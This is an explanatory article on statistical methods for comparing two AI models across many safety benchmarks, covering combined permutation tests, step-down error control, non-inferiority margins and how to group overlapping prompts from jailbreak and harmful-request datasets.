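# Comparing two AI models across many safety benchmarks with combined permutation tests and step-down error control

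## The problem with reading safety benchmarks one at a time

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. It measures one kind of unwanted behaviour in an AI model, such as helping with harmful requests, complying with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse), relying on social stereotypes, or refusing harmless questions. Developers run many such benchmarks before a release. Combined permutation tests with step-down error control are a statistical method for comparing two models on the whole set. The method tests whether the models differ on any benchmark, then lists the benchmarks on which they differ, while limiting the chance that the list contains any false entries. Scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated, and the method allows for this without requiring users to specify how they are correlated.

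The typical user has a new model, its predecessor and a table of small differences between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains several such tables. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic published the card on September 1, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer versions of the models in November, but the September figures are enough to show the difficulty. The table below lists twelve of them. Model A is the predecessor, Mythos 5, and model B is Mythos 5.1, both without the standing instructions that Anthropic's consumer product adds. A positive number in the last column means the newer model did worse.

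| Benchmark and what it counts | Mythos 5 (A) | Mythos 5.1 (B) | Worsening, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single turn: harmless answers | 97.09% ± 0.20 | 94.67% ± 0.73 | +2.42 |
| Benign requests, single turn: refusals | 0.03% ± 0.02 | 0% | −0.03 |
| Child safety, single turn: harmless answers | 100% | 99.90% ± 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Child safety, conversations: appropriate throughout | 89% ± 5 | 84% ± 6 | +5 |
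| Suicide and self-harm, single turn: harmless answers | 99.67% ± 0.22 | 99.30% ± 0.34 | +0.37 |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations: appropriate throughout | 54% ± 14 | 60% ± 14 | −6 |
| Disordered eating, single turn: harmless answers | 97.88% ± 0.66 | 95.69% ± 0.96 | +2.19 |
| Election integrity, single turn: harmless answers | 100% | 99.67% ± 0.66 | +0.33 |
| Election integrity, conversations: appropriate throughout | 93% ± 5 | 90% ± 5 | +3 |
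| Stereotype questions (BBQ) with enough context: correct answers | 84.1% | 89.9% | −5.8 |
| Stereotype questions (BBQ) with too little context: correct answers | 99.9% | 100% | −0.1 |
| Malicious requests to a coding agent: refusals | 90.7% | 90.3% | +0.4 |

Eight of the twelve rows got worse and four improved. Anthropic summarizes the results as "mixed", and it is hard to conclude more by eye. If each row were independent and equally likely to get worse or improve, eight or more would get worse about 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence.

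The margins help somewhat. Nine rows have one, and if the errors are independent, a reader can combine the two models' margins by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In six of the nine rows, the change is smaller than the combined margin. The drop on harmful requests is about three times its combined margin, which is hard to attribute to chance whether the ± means one standard error or a 95% interval. The drop on disordered eating is 1.9 times its combined margin, which would be clear if the margins are 95% intervals but borderline if they are standard errors. The last three rows have no margin, although one of them has the second-largest change in the table. Another has a change of only 0.4 points, which is two or three runs out of 610, since Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding prompts ten times each.

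Other recent cards treat uncertainty differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports changes from Gemini 3.6 Flash without margins of error. Text safety violations rose by 1.17 percentage points, multilingual violations fell by 0.48, and unjustified refusals rose by 0.84. Google DeepMind concludes that the two models perform similarly. It says it expects some variation in these automated results and relies on a manual review, which found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests. For image inputs, it calls a regression on hateful content "not statistically significant" without naming the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin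 of error".

These remarks are reasonable for single benchmarks, but problems arise when someone reads twelve or twenty of them in a row and forms a view of the model.

### One benchmark: the permutation test

The null hypothesis for a single benchmark is that the two models do not differ on it. If that is true, any gap in their scores is due to chance in how the models generated their answers and how the grader marked them. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Evaluators commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and so accept a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm on any benchmark where the models do not differ.

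People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the models are the same. The p-value is also a poor guide to whether a gap matters, because with enough prompts even a trivial gap produces a tiny one.

Calculating a p-value requires knowing how large a gap chance alone would produce. Textbook formulas derive this from assumptions about the shape of the data, such as a bell curve. The permutation test, which goes back to Ronald Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman in the 1930s, derives it from the data themselves. Suppose both models answer the same prompts. Each prompt then gives a pair of scores, and the score difference is model B's score minus model A's, oriented so that a positive value means B is less safe. If the models do not differ, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Swapping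 the labels within one pair reverses the sign of its score difference, so the swap is called a sign flip.

Suppose a judge scores two models' answers to five prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 10, and model B's scores minus model A's are +4, +3, +2, +1 and −1, which add up to 9. Under the null hypothesis, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely arrangements. Three of them total 9 or more. The one with every sign positive gives 11, and the two with just one of the 1s negative give 9. The p-value is therefore 3/32, or about 0.094, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even though model B looked worse on four of the five prompts.

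Real benchmarks are too large for listing every arrangement. Anthropic's single-turn election benchmark, for example, has 300 harmful prompts and so 2³⁰⁰ arrangements. The logic is the same, but a computer draws several thousand arrangements at random and counts how many match or exceed the observed total.

Some prompts are hard for any model. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt cancels this shared difficulty, but the margin printed beside each model's own rate still includes it. Two models' margins can therefore overlap even when the paired comparison shows a clear difference between them.

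The permutation test assumes exchangeability, which is stricter than equal averages because it concerns the whole distribution of the scores. Flipping each prompt separately is valid only if the prompts are independent. Ten runs of one coding prompt, for instance, have to be flipped together.

### Many benchmarks: how false alarms add up

Now let the evaluator run twenty such tests, each at the 0.05 level, on two models that do not differ on anything. The probability of at least one false rejection among all the benchmarks tested together is the family-wise error rate, an idea that John Tukey developed in 1953. If the twenty tests are independent, each stays quiet with probability 0.95, and all of them stay quiet with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The family-wise error rate is the remainder:

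1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The table has twelve rows, and for twelve independent tests the chance is 46%.

At the other extreme, suppose the twenty benchmarks are the same benchmark under twenty names. Either all of them give a false positive or none does, so the family-wise error rate is 5%, exactly as for one test. Between these extremes, ten independent pairs of duplicates give a rate of 40%, the same as ten independent tests, and four independent groups of five duplicates give 19%.

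Twenty tests at the 0.05 level produce one false alarm on average, whether or not the tests are correlated. Correlation changes how the false alarms cluster. If the tests are independent, most comparisons have one or two. If they are twenty copies of the same test, 95% of comparisons have none and the other 5% have twenty. A long column of regressions in a system card may therefore be evidence of a broad decline, or of a single chance result that appears in many rows.

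Without a correction for multiple tests, an evaluator will raise too many false alarms, but an overly strict correction will miss real regressions, which is probably the worse mistake in a safety evaluation. Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty benchmarks the threshold for each falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. If the benchmarks are near-copies of one another, the family-wise error rate is then about 0.25% instead of the intended 5%, and a regression with a p-value of 0.01 goes unreported.

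Real suites lie between twenty separate tests and twenty copies of one, and there are three common reasons for the dependence.

- **Shared prompts.** Two benchmarks may draw on the same or nearly the same text, as the two BBQ rows do, where one version of a question is the other with a sentence or so of context added.
- **Shared raters or AI judges.** If one grader marks several benchmarks, any habit it has of marking one model's style harshly shifts all of them; in Anthropic's political evaluation a Claude model grades each response on even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals.
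- **Shared checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, and because Anthropic ran this whole group of evaluations on one final checkpoint, an accident of that training run can appear in every row.

Disordered eating also appears twice in the table, once among the policy areas that make up the overall rate for harmful requests and once in its own row. The two clearest drops are therefore partly the same drop.

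Dependence can also raise the false-alarm rate. A checkpoint that happens to be slightly more cautious than usual will look better on harmful requests and worse on over-refusal. When errors go in opposite directions like this, the family-wise error rate can exceed the rate for independent tests. The excess is usually small in practice, but it is another reason to be wary of guessing the dependence from benchmark names.

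Twenty benchmarks have 190 pairwise correlations to estimate, and even these would not determine how often three or four false alarms coincide. A permutation test avoids estimating them by applying each sign flip to a prompt's scores in every benchmark at once (synchronised flips) and recomputing all the test results together. The results of duplicate benchmarks then change together from one set of flips to the next, while those of unrelated benchmarks change separately. Over thousands of sets of flips, one can count how often chance alone produces at least one extreme result somewhere in the suite, given the dependence between the scores.

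Reading benchmarks one at a time can also hide a real difference. A model may be slightly worse on every benchmark, with each change inside its margin, so a reader accepts every row without considering the combined decline. The neuroimaging statistics blog Brainder describes much the same situation in a brain scanning study, in which researchers applied painful stimulation to the face, hand and foot of 12 people. Separate permutation tests found no effect for any of the three, but a test that combined them found a response across large parts of the anterior insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex. This is one dataset, picked by people presenting their own version of the method, so it shows that combining tests can detect an effect that separate tests miss but gives little idea of how often it will.

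### Where the methods come from

The combined test in that example is nonparametric combination (NPC), which Fortunato Pesarin, a statistician at the University of Padua, set out in papers of 1990 and 1992. NPC first runs a permutation test on each variable, applying the same flips to all of them. It then uses a rule to merge the separate p-values into one number, which the analyst compares with the values the same rule gives under those flips. "Nonparametric" here refers mainly to the dependence between the tests, for which the analyst needs no formula.

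R. Clifford Blair and Walter Karniski arrived at the idea independently, as Brainder notes, and published it in 1993 as a way to compare waveforms in psychophysiology. By 2010 the approach had spread widely. Pesarin and Salmaso review it in *The permutation testing approach* and mention clinical trials, engineering, epidemiology and psychology as sources of problems it suits.

A combined test can show that two models differ on at least one benchmark, but not which ones. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed tools for identifying them. Their 1993 book *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing* showed how to correct each p-value for the number of tests by resampling the data, which lets the correction adapt to the dependence between tests. The correction is mild when the tests largely duplicate one another and close to Bonferroni's when they are unrelated.

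The procedure for comparing two AI models combines these methods and adds no new statistical theory. An evaluator can generate one set of synchronised flips and use it for both Pesarin's combined test and a Westfall-Young-style correction. The evaluator still has to decide which scores may be swapped with which. The older literature cannot supply that decision, because it depends on how the evaluator collected the prompts, who or what graded the answers, and how many checkpoints of each model there were.

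## Deciding what question to test and which benchmarks belong to it

An evaluator who asks whether a new model is less safe than the old one could be asking at least four things: whether the models differ on any benchmark, in either direction; whether the new model is worse on at least one benchmark; whether it is worse on an average of the benchmarks; or whether it can be shown to be no worse on any of them. Each question needs its own test, and the same scores can lead to a yes on one and a no on another.

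Let δₖ be the true mean score difference on benchmark k, taken over an unlimited supply of similar prompts and answers. As before, a positive value means that model B is less safe. In the hypotheses, ∩ (intersection) means that a statement holds for every benchmark, and ∪ (union) means that it holds for at least one.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Different anywhere? | ∩ (δₖ = 0) | ∪ (δₖ ≠ 0) |
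| Worse anywhere? | ∩ (δₖ ≤ 0) | ∪ (δₖ > 0) |
| Worse overall, with weights wₖ? | Σ wₖδₖ ≤ 0 | Σ wₖδₖ > 0 |
| No worse anywhere? | ∪ (δₖ > 0) | ∩ (δₖ ≤ 0) |

Statisticians call a test of "different anywhere" or "worse anywhere" a union-intersection test, because the alternative is a union and the null hypothesis is an intersection. Strong evidence on one benchmark is enough to reject the null hypothesis, so the evaluator has to correct for the number of tests. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, point out that running such a test at the 0.05 level is equivalent to holding the family-wise error rate at 0.05. Nonparametric combination has the same null hypothesis, but it can also reject because of moderate evidence spread over many benchmarks. Even then, rejecting the null hypothesis of "worse anywhere" supports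 only the claim that B is worse on at least one benchmark, which is easy to misread as "worse overall".

The claim "no worse anywhere" requires an intersection-union test, in which every partial test must succeed. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of benchmarks, because the claim can be wrongly accepted only if a partial test falsely succeeds on a benchmark where B is worse. The probability of that is at most 0.05, regardless of the results on the other benchmarks or how the scores are correlated. The p-value of the whole test is the largest of the partial p-values.

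The intersection-union test can be strict even without a correction. Winkler and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the pain data described earlier. Several combined tests found widespread responses. The intersection-union test required the same place to respond to stimulation of the face, hand and foot, and it found only one isolated point.

"Worse overall" is a single hypothesis about a weighted average, so one permutation test on the weighted score differences is enough to test it. The difficulty is choosing the weights, because a gain on one benchmark can offset a loss on another.

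### Showing that a model is no worse

If a test for "worse anywhere" finds nothing, the new model may still be worse somewhere, because a small or noisy benchmark can miss a large decline. In the Anthropic table, appropriate behaviour in child safety conversations fell from 89% ± 5 to 84% ± 6. If the margins are 95% intervals, the combined margin is about 8 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point improvement to a 13-point decline. A test would not reject the null hypothesis here, even though the decline could be large.

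To support a claim of "no worse", the evaluator has to put the burden of proof the other way round, and this requires a margin. Suppose two models are identical. A test that passes a very slightly worse model only 5% of the time will also pass the identical model about 5% of the time, since it can hardly tell the two cases apart. Statisticians therefore test non-inferiority, which means being worse by less than a stated margin εₖ:

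- null hypothesis: ∪ (δₖ ≥ εₖ), worse by at least the margin on some benchmark
- alternative hypothesis: ∩ (δₖ < εₖ), within the margin on every benchmark

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice and sets it before anyone sees the data. Its margin for accuracy is 2 points, and it advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tests whether a technique for generating text faster changes a model's safety, and applies a margin of 3 points in either direction to both safety and capability tasks.

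A uniform margin is convenient but probably wrong for safety benchmarks, where failures are often rare. In the Anthropic table, Mythos 5 gave harmful answers to 2.9% of harmful requests. A 3-point margin would allow its successor to give twice as many and still pass. Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of benign requests, so the same margin would allow a hundredfold increase in those refusals. It seems better to base each margin on how many extra failures the developer would tolerate.

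Smaller non-inferiority margins require more prompts. Suppose each answer is either safe or unsafe, and two equally safe models get different scores on 10% of prompts. By the usual large-sample formula, an evaluator needs about 1,550 independent prompts for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 2-point margin at the 0.05 level. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. With 300 prompts, the smallest margin that gives the same chance is about 4.5 points.

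Adding benchmarks lowers the chance of passing them all. If twelve independent benchmarks each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all twelve pass is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Raising that to 80% requires a 98% chance on each benchmark, which takes about 3,500 prompts per benchmark. Positive correlation between the benchmarks reduces this problem, but a long list is still hard to pass, even for a model that is good enough on every benchmark. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, 25 of 27 comparisons pass the test. The other two are capability tasks with an observed difference of exactly zero, and the paper attributes their failure to how its interval formula behaves at the top of the scale. A claim that requires all 27 comparisons to pass would still fail.

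### Margins in a permutation test

Pesarin, Salmaso and colleagues have developed permutation tests with margins for a single outcome. Their paper *Testing for equivalence and non-inferiority* gives step-by-step algorithms for two opposite set-ups. In the first, the null hypothesis is that the difference is outside the margins. The test uses the larger of two one-sided p-values, and rejection shows equivalence. In the second, the null hypothesis is that the difference is inside the margins. The test uses the smaller p-value, and rejection shows a difference. Pesarin and colleagues argue that neither set-up suits every problem and that the choice depends on which conclusion the researcher most needs to reach reliably.

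Arboretti, Carrozzo and colleagues (2018) showed in *Testing for equivalence* that equivalence can be hard to establish. In their simulations, with 12 observations per group and margins of 0.4 standard deviations, identical treatments met the usual standard of passing both one-sided tests at 0.05 only 0.1% of the time. Recalibrating the thresholds raised this to 7.6%. They note that non-inferiority, which has only one side, reduces to a standard one-sided test and avoids these difficulties.

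The test becomes strict again when B must pass on every one of many benchmarks, and recalibration cannot correct for this. If B is worse by exactly the margin on one benchmark and far better on all the others, the result depends entirely on that one test, so its threshold has to stay at 0.05.

Margins are also useful in a test for "worse anywhere", because they keep trivial gaps from raising an alarm in large samples. Pesarin, Salmaso and Arboretti Giancristofaro (2016), in *Union–intersection permutation solution for two-sample equivalence testing*, proved that in a two-sided test, as the samples grow, the probability of rejection goes to zero for differences inside the margins and to one for differences outside them. Arboretti Giancristofaro, Carrozzo and colleagues (2017), in *A multivariate extension of union-intersection permutation solution for two-sample testing*, extended the approach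 to several outcomes. For an evaluator, the one-sided version has the null hypothesis ∩ (δₖ ≤ εₖ) and raises an alarm only if B is worse by more than the margin on at least one benchmark.

A plain sign-flip test checks for a difference of zero. To test against a margin, the evaluator subtracts the margin from every score difference and then flips the signs of the results. Take the five harmfulness differences from the earlier example, +4, +3, +2, +1 and −1, and a margin of 3 points on the 10-point scale. The shifted values are +1, 0, −1, −2 and −4, which add up to −6. Of the 32 sign arrangements, six give a sum of −6 or less, so the p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19. The mean difference of 1.8 is well below the margin, but five prompts are too few to show non-inferiority.

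Shifting the scores also requires assuming that the shifted differences are symmetric around zero when the true difference equals the margin, because the flips can no longer be justified by treating the labels as arbitrary. This assumption holds if B's scores are distributed like A's plus a constant. It cannot hold exactly for yes-or-no scores with a 2-point margin, because the possible differences of −1, 0 and +1 become −1.02, −0.02 and +0.98.

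With many independent prompts, the total is close to a bell curve and the error is small, but the error may not be small on short benchmarks. In simulations with skewed errors, Winkler and colleagues found that sign flips produced too few false alarms. But they were testing a regression slope, so the result may not carry over to shifted yes-or-no scores.

An evaluator can avoid the shift by using a confidence interval. Under the rule in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, the evaluator declares non-inferiority if the upper limit of the 95% interval for the difference is below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a large-sample version that accounts for the correlation between the scores of two models tested on the same clustered data. Since the intersection-union test requires only that each partial test be valid, an evaluator can use intervals for yes-or-no benchmarks and permutation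 tests for the rest.

### Which direction counts as worse

A one-sided test requires the evaluator to decide what "worse" means on each benchmark and to reverse the sign of any score where higher is better. The decision is easy for harmful requests. For over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), this report counts more refusals as worse, and so as a positive score difference, although a more cautious model is arguably safer in a narrow sense.

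A model that improves on one kind of benchmark often gets worse on the other, as in the earlier example of a slightly more cautious checkpoint. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tests safety training in many languages, reports attack success and over-refusal rates as separate outcomes for this kind of comparison. If an evaluator combines them in a one-sided test, a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

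When the direction of any change is unknown in advance, the evaluator can run the combination both ways and take the larger result. With Fisher's combining function, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, the two-direction statistic is

T = max(−2 Σ ln pₖ, −2 Σ ln qₖ)

where pₖ is the one-sided p-value for B being worse on benchmark k and qₖ is the one for B being better. Winkler and colleagues write 1 − pₖ in place of qₖ. In a permutation test with ties the two are not quite equal, and 1 − pₖ can be zero, which has no logarithm, so it is safer to calculate qₖ directly. The evaluator recalculates T under every set of synchronised flips, and this accounts for having looked in both directions.

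Karl Pearson proposed the statistic in 1934. Owen (2009), in *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited*, arrived at it again through a search for age-related genes among 8,932 genes measured in 16 mouse tissues. Such a gene would probably change in the same direction in most tissues, but nobody knew which direction. Owen found that the statistic has an advantage over two-sided tests when most real effects share a sign, and that it still works if a few differ.

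This test is not designed to detect trade-offs. The table below gives p-values for two independent benchmarks whose score differences are each two standard errors from zero. All of them use Fisher's combining function.

| Combination | B worse on both | B worse on one, better on the other | B better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, for B worse | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.999 |
| Two-direction | 0.009 | 0.2 | 0.009 |
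| Two-sided | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Only the two-sided combination detects the trade-off, but a general decline could also produce a significant result. If trade-offs are a concern, one reasonable plan is to combine the harmful-compliance benchmarks and the over-refusal benchmarks separately, each in its own direction, and correct for running two combined tests. The two-direction statistic suits a comparison of models from different developers, where neither model is the other's predecessor and either might be safer.

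### Which benchmarks enter, and with what weight

The family is the set of benchmarks that the evaluator tests together, and every claim about the family-wise error rate refers to it. The choice of benchmarks can determine the result of the comparison, because safety benchmarks do not agree very well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five safety suites on 26 small open models, ranging from GPT-2 to recent models with up to 4 billion parameters. On four suites they scored an answer 1 if safe, 0.5 if ambiguous and 0 if harmful, and on the fifth, BBQ, they counted correct answers. The rankings varied substantially across suites. For example, StableLM 2 came first on AirBench, which draws on regulations and company policies, but tied for twelfth on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests.

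Two of their models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (model A) and Gemma 2 2B (model B), illustrate how this affects a comparison.

| Suite | Mean safety score, A | Mean safety score, B | Harmful answers, A | Harmful answers, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 0.61 | 0.67 | 36% | 24% |
| SALAD-Bench | 0.88 | 0.69 | 4% | 4% |
| HarmBench | 0.82 | 0.86 | 13% | 1% |

B averages 0.74 across the three suites and A averages 0.77, so B looks worse overall. Without SALAD-Bench, B looks better by 5 points. If the evaluator counts only harmful answers, B is no worse on any of the three and much better on two. The whole gap on SALAD-Bench comes from ambiguous labels, which made up 54% of B's results and 16% of A's.

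Shaik and colleagues argue that ambiguous labels partly reflect how well a model writes, and they found that rankings changed when they scored these labels differently. Larger models received far fewer of them on AirBench, so the problem is probably milder for the models that major developers release.

The evaluator therefore has to fix the test plan before running the models, because choosing benchmarks after seeing the results undermines the error guarantee. The plan should state each benchmark's version, the score it contributes, how ambiguous answers are treated, the direction of the comparison, and any margin or weight. It should also say whether the family includes a total score or its component scores, since including both counts some of the same evidence twice, as with the harmful-request and disordered-eating rows in the Anthropic table. A benchmark that could not change the decision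 is best left out because it reduces statistical power.

Listing a benchmark twice in a family affects some tests but not others. The test for "no worse anywhere" uses the largest p-value, which stays the same. Tippett's combining function, which uses only the smallest p-value, is also unaffected, because under synchronised flips an exact copy always has the same p-value as the original. Fisher's function counts the benchmark twice. Its false-alarm rate stays correct, since the same double counting occurs under every set of flips, but the test becomes more sensitive to that benchmark and less to the others. For "worse overall", the copy doubles the benchmark's weight. In the example above, four extra copies of AirBench would turn B's 3-point deficit into a 2-point lead.

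Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured this effect on 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks, one at a time, they added four exact copies and ranked all the models again. When they averaged standardised scores, models moved by an average of 5.9 places. When they first adjusted for the benchmarks' difficulty but still weighted every listing equally, the average move was 1.95 places. Replacing equal weights with density weighting reduced it to 0.63. Density weighting gives a benchmark less weight the more closely its description resembles those of others, so five identical listings with no other close neighbours share the weight of one.

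Density weighting did worse than equal weighting, with a displacement of 0.76 places compared with 0.68, when only a quarter of the models with reported scores on the original benchmark also had them on the copies. Lin and Lin removed this reversal by calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks on which it had reported scores. An evaluator who runs both models on every benchmark avoids this problem.

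Density weighting improved stability but did not clearly improve predictions of rankings on benchmarks held out of the fit. Benchmarks with similar descriptions may not have correlated scores, so the weights cannot replace synchronised flips. The weights are useful for a test planned in advance because they depend only on the descriptions, so an evaluator can calculate them before either model has answered a prompt.

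## Choosing what to swap when prompts, raters or checkpoints are shared

After fixing the family of benchmarks, the evaluator has to decide which scores to swap together. This step matters most for the procedure's validity, because swapping the wrong units makes every later p-value wrong.

The data form a table with one row per prompt and one column per benchmark. Each cell holds the difference between the two models' scores, or is empty if the benchmark does not contain that prompt. If the models answered a prompt several times, the difference is between their average scores. In the invented example below, a judge scored answers on the first two benchmarks from 0 to 10 for harmfulness, and the last column counts refusals.

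| Prompt | Prompt group | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a fake charity | 1 | +3 | +2 | |
| Plan a fake charity, inside a role-play | 1 | | +4 | |
| Name businesses that misused donations | 1 | | | −1 |
| Write a phishing email | 2 | −1 | | |
| Draft an email that steals passwords | 2 | −2 | −1 | |
| Explain how door locks work | 3 | | | 0 |

The unit to swap is the largest set of scores that depend on one another for reasons other than a difference between the models, and the evaluator has to swap it in every benchmark at once. Here the three charity prompts form one prompt group. Swapping it changes the differences +3, +2, +4 and −1 to −3, −2, −4 and +1. The total for harmful requests falls from 0 to −6 and the total for jailbreaks from +5 to −7, while over-refusal rises from −1 to +1. Swapping the whole group together preserves the correlations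 between benchmarks, including negative ones.

### Why related prompts have to move together

Score differences exclude the difficulty that a prompt poses for both models, but they are still correlated on related prompts because models differ by topic. One model may be more likely to discuss explosives and the other more likely to discuss fraud, even if they are equally safe on average. Such a tendency shifts the score difference on every prompt about that topic.

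Grouping similar prompts and swapping them together can greatly change the p-value. AdvBench is a widely reused set of 520 harmful requests written by a language model. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. Suppose model B complies with all 24, model A refuses them all, and the models behave identically on the other 496. If the evaluator swaps the model labels on each prompt separately, only one arrangement in 2²⁴ gives a total as high as the observed one, so the p-value is about 1 in 17 million. If the 24 prompts are swapped as one group, the p-value is 1/2, because they count as a single difference that could as easily have favored the other model.

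Both calculations are defensible, but they answer different questions. Model B did worse on those 24 prompts, and an evaluator who cares only about these 520 prompts could swap the model labels on each prompt separately, provided every answer was generated and graded independently. For a claim about similar prompts in general, 24 versions of one request provide little more evidence than one version.

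When it is unclear whether two prompts belong together, grouping them is the safer choice. Units that are too large reduce the test's power but keep it valid, whereas units that are too small produce false alarms.

### How much benchmarks overlap

Safety benchmarks often contain material from earlier ones. The table below gives the sources of three benchmarks that an evaluator might easily put in the same family. The figures come from Souly and colleagues' paper, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) and *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

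| Benchmark | Prompts | From AdvBench | From other earlier sources | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, harmful behaviours | 100 | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 | 67 | 221 |
| SALAD-Bench, base questions | 21,318 | 359 | 5,526 | 15,433 |

A family with all three benchmarks could include the same AdvBench request three times. StrongREJECT and SALAD-Bench also take 35 and 93 prompts, respectively, from "Do Anything Now", a collection of prompts from a study of jailbreaks found online. Each of the three teams took steps to avoid duplicates within its own benchmark, but duplicates can remain across benchmarks.

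Two benchmarks can overlap because both drew on the same earlier dataset, even if neither copied the other. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training and testing content filters, compared its prompts with three existing datasets. It counted a prompt as overlapping if its sentence embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) had a similarity above 0.9 with that of any prompt in the other dataset. The overlap was 5.1% with WildGuardMix, 5.7% with SALAD-Bench and 18.6% with BeaverTails. The overlap with BeaverTails is higher because both datasets draw on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic released. SALAD-Bench took 4,843 of its base questions from collections with the same "HH" prefix, so it probably shares some of this source material.

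Not all question sets overlap. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared the 298 prompts in one of its question sets with the 200 in another and found no pair that reached even its lower similarity threshold.

JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a benign one on the same topic, which evaluators can use to measure over-refusal. In one pair, the harmful request is to plan a fake charity and the benign request is to describe businesses that misused donations. Since caution about a topic tends to move the two scores in opposite directions, each pair should form one prompt group, even if the evaluator puts the harmful and benign halves in separate columns.

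A single base question can appear in several parts of SALAD-Bench. Li and colleagues selected about 4,000 base questions and applied several jailbreak methods to each, which produced about 240,000 candidates, or roughly 60 per question. They kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe answers. They also turned some questions into pairs of multiple-choice items, one asking for the safe options and the other for the unsafe ones.

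### Building the prompt groups

To build prompt groups, the evaluator first puts each prompt in the family in its own group, then merges two groups whenever a prompt in one is linked to a prompt in the other. In graph theory, the resulting groups are called connected components. If prompt 1 is a near-copy of prompt 2, and prompt 2 shares a base question with prompt 3, all three end up in one group, even if prompts 1 and 3 look unrelated.

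Exact matching does not reliably find the links. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of how late pretraining affects later safety, checked 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts against its training data and found 196 overlaps, 185 of them exact. In *FUSE*, by contrast, exact matching would have found nothing, because none of the 200 harm-related questions were identical, but 38 were redundant at a similarity of 0.80.

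*FUSE* measures similarity by breaking each prompt into overlapping eight-character strings and dividing the number of strings two prompts share by the number that appear in either. This works well for lightly edited questions but badly for jailbreaks. If a 1,000-character role-play contains a 100-character question, the role-play and the original question share 93 of 993 strings, a similarity of only 0.09. Sentence embeddings may also miss a question inside a long wrapper. It is better to link such prompts by their metadata, such as the base question's identifier, the source dataset or the template name.

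If every question appears in every jailbreak template, grouping prompts that share either a question or a template puts the whole benchmark in one group. The evaluator then has to choose whether the claim should cover new questions or new templates, since a single test of this kind does not support both. Grouping by question treats the templates as fixed, so the conclusion applies to new questions in those templates. To generalise to new templates, the evaluator would group by template instead and would need enough of them.

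A loose similarity threshold can also merge most of a benchmark into one group through long chains of weakly similar items. It therefore helps to inspect the largest groups by hand and to specify the threshold in the test plan.

Instead of grouping duplicate prompts, the evaluator can delete them. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pools prompts from seven sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and removes near-duplicates before any testing, which leaves about 43,000 prompts. This is sensible for a new dataset, but grouping is usually better for a comparison on existing benchmarks because it leaves each benchmark's published score unchanged. Deletion also forces the evaluator to decide which benchmark loses a shared prompt.

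### When benchmarks share only some prompts

Nonparametric combination originally assumed that every measurement came from the same subjects. Biologists often have datasets that share only some of their subjects, and *omicsNPC* (Karathanasis, Tsamardinos and Lagani, 2016) extends the method to cover them. It keeps all the samples, applies a common relabelling to those that appear in more than one dataset, and relabels the rest independently. If the datasets have no samples in common, the method becomes a permutation version of meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies.

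With sign flips, the evaluator can follow this rule by drawing one random sign for each prompt group and using it in every benchmark where the group appears. The sign of a group that appears in only one benchmark has no effect on the other benchmarks.

Keeping only the shared prompts can discard most of the data. Judging by their listed sources, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT have at most 18 AdvBench prompts in common, so the evaluator would lose at least 82% of JailbreakBench and 94% of StrongREJECT. *Non-parametric combination analysis of multiple data types* (Fernandes, Morikawa and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on immune cells from people with and without multiple sclerosis, some of whom had provided only one of two cell types. Using all the samples gave more power, and the researchers found no specific bias from the unpaired ones. This is modest evidence because it comes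 from a single dataset for which the right answer was unknown. The stronger argument for the sign-flip version is that every combination of signs is equally likely under the null hypothesis, regardless of which entries are missing.

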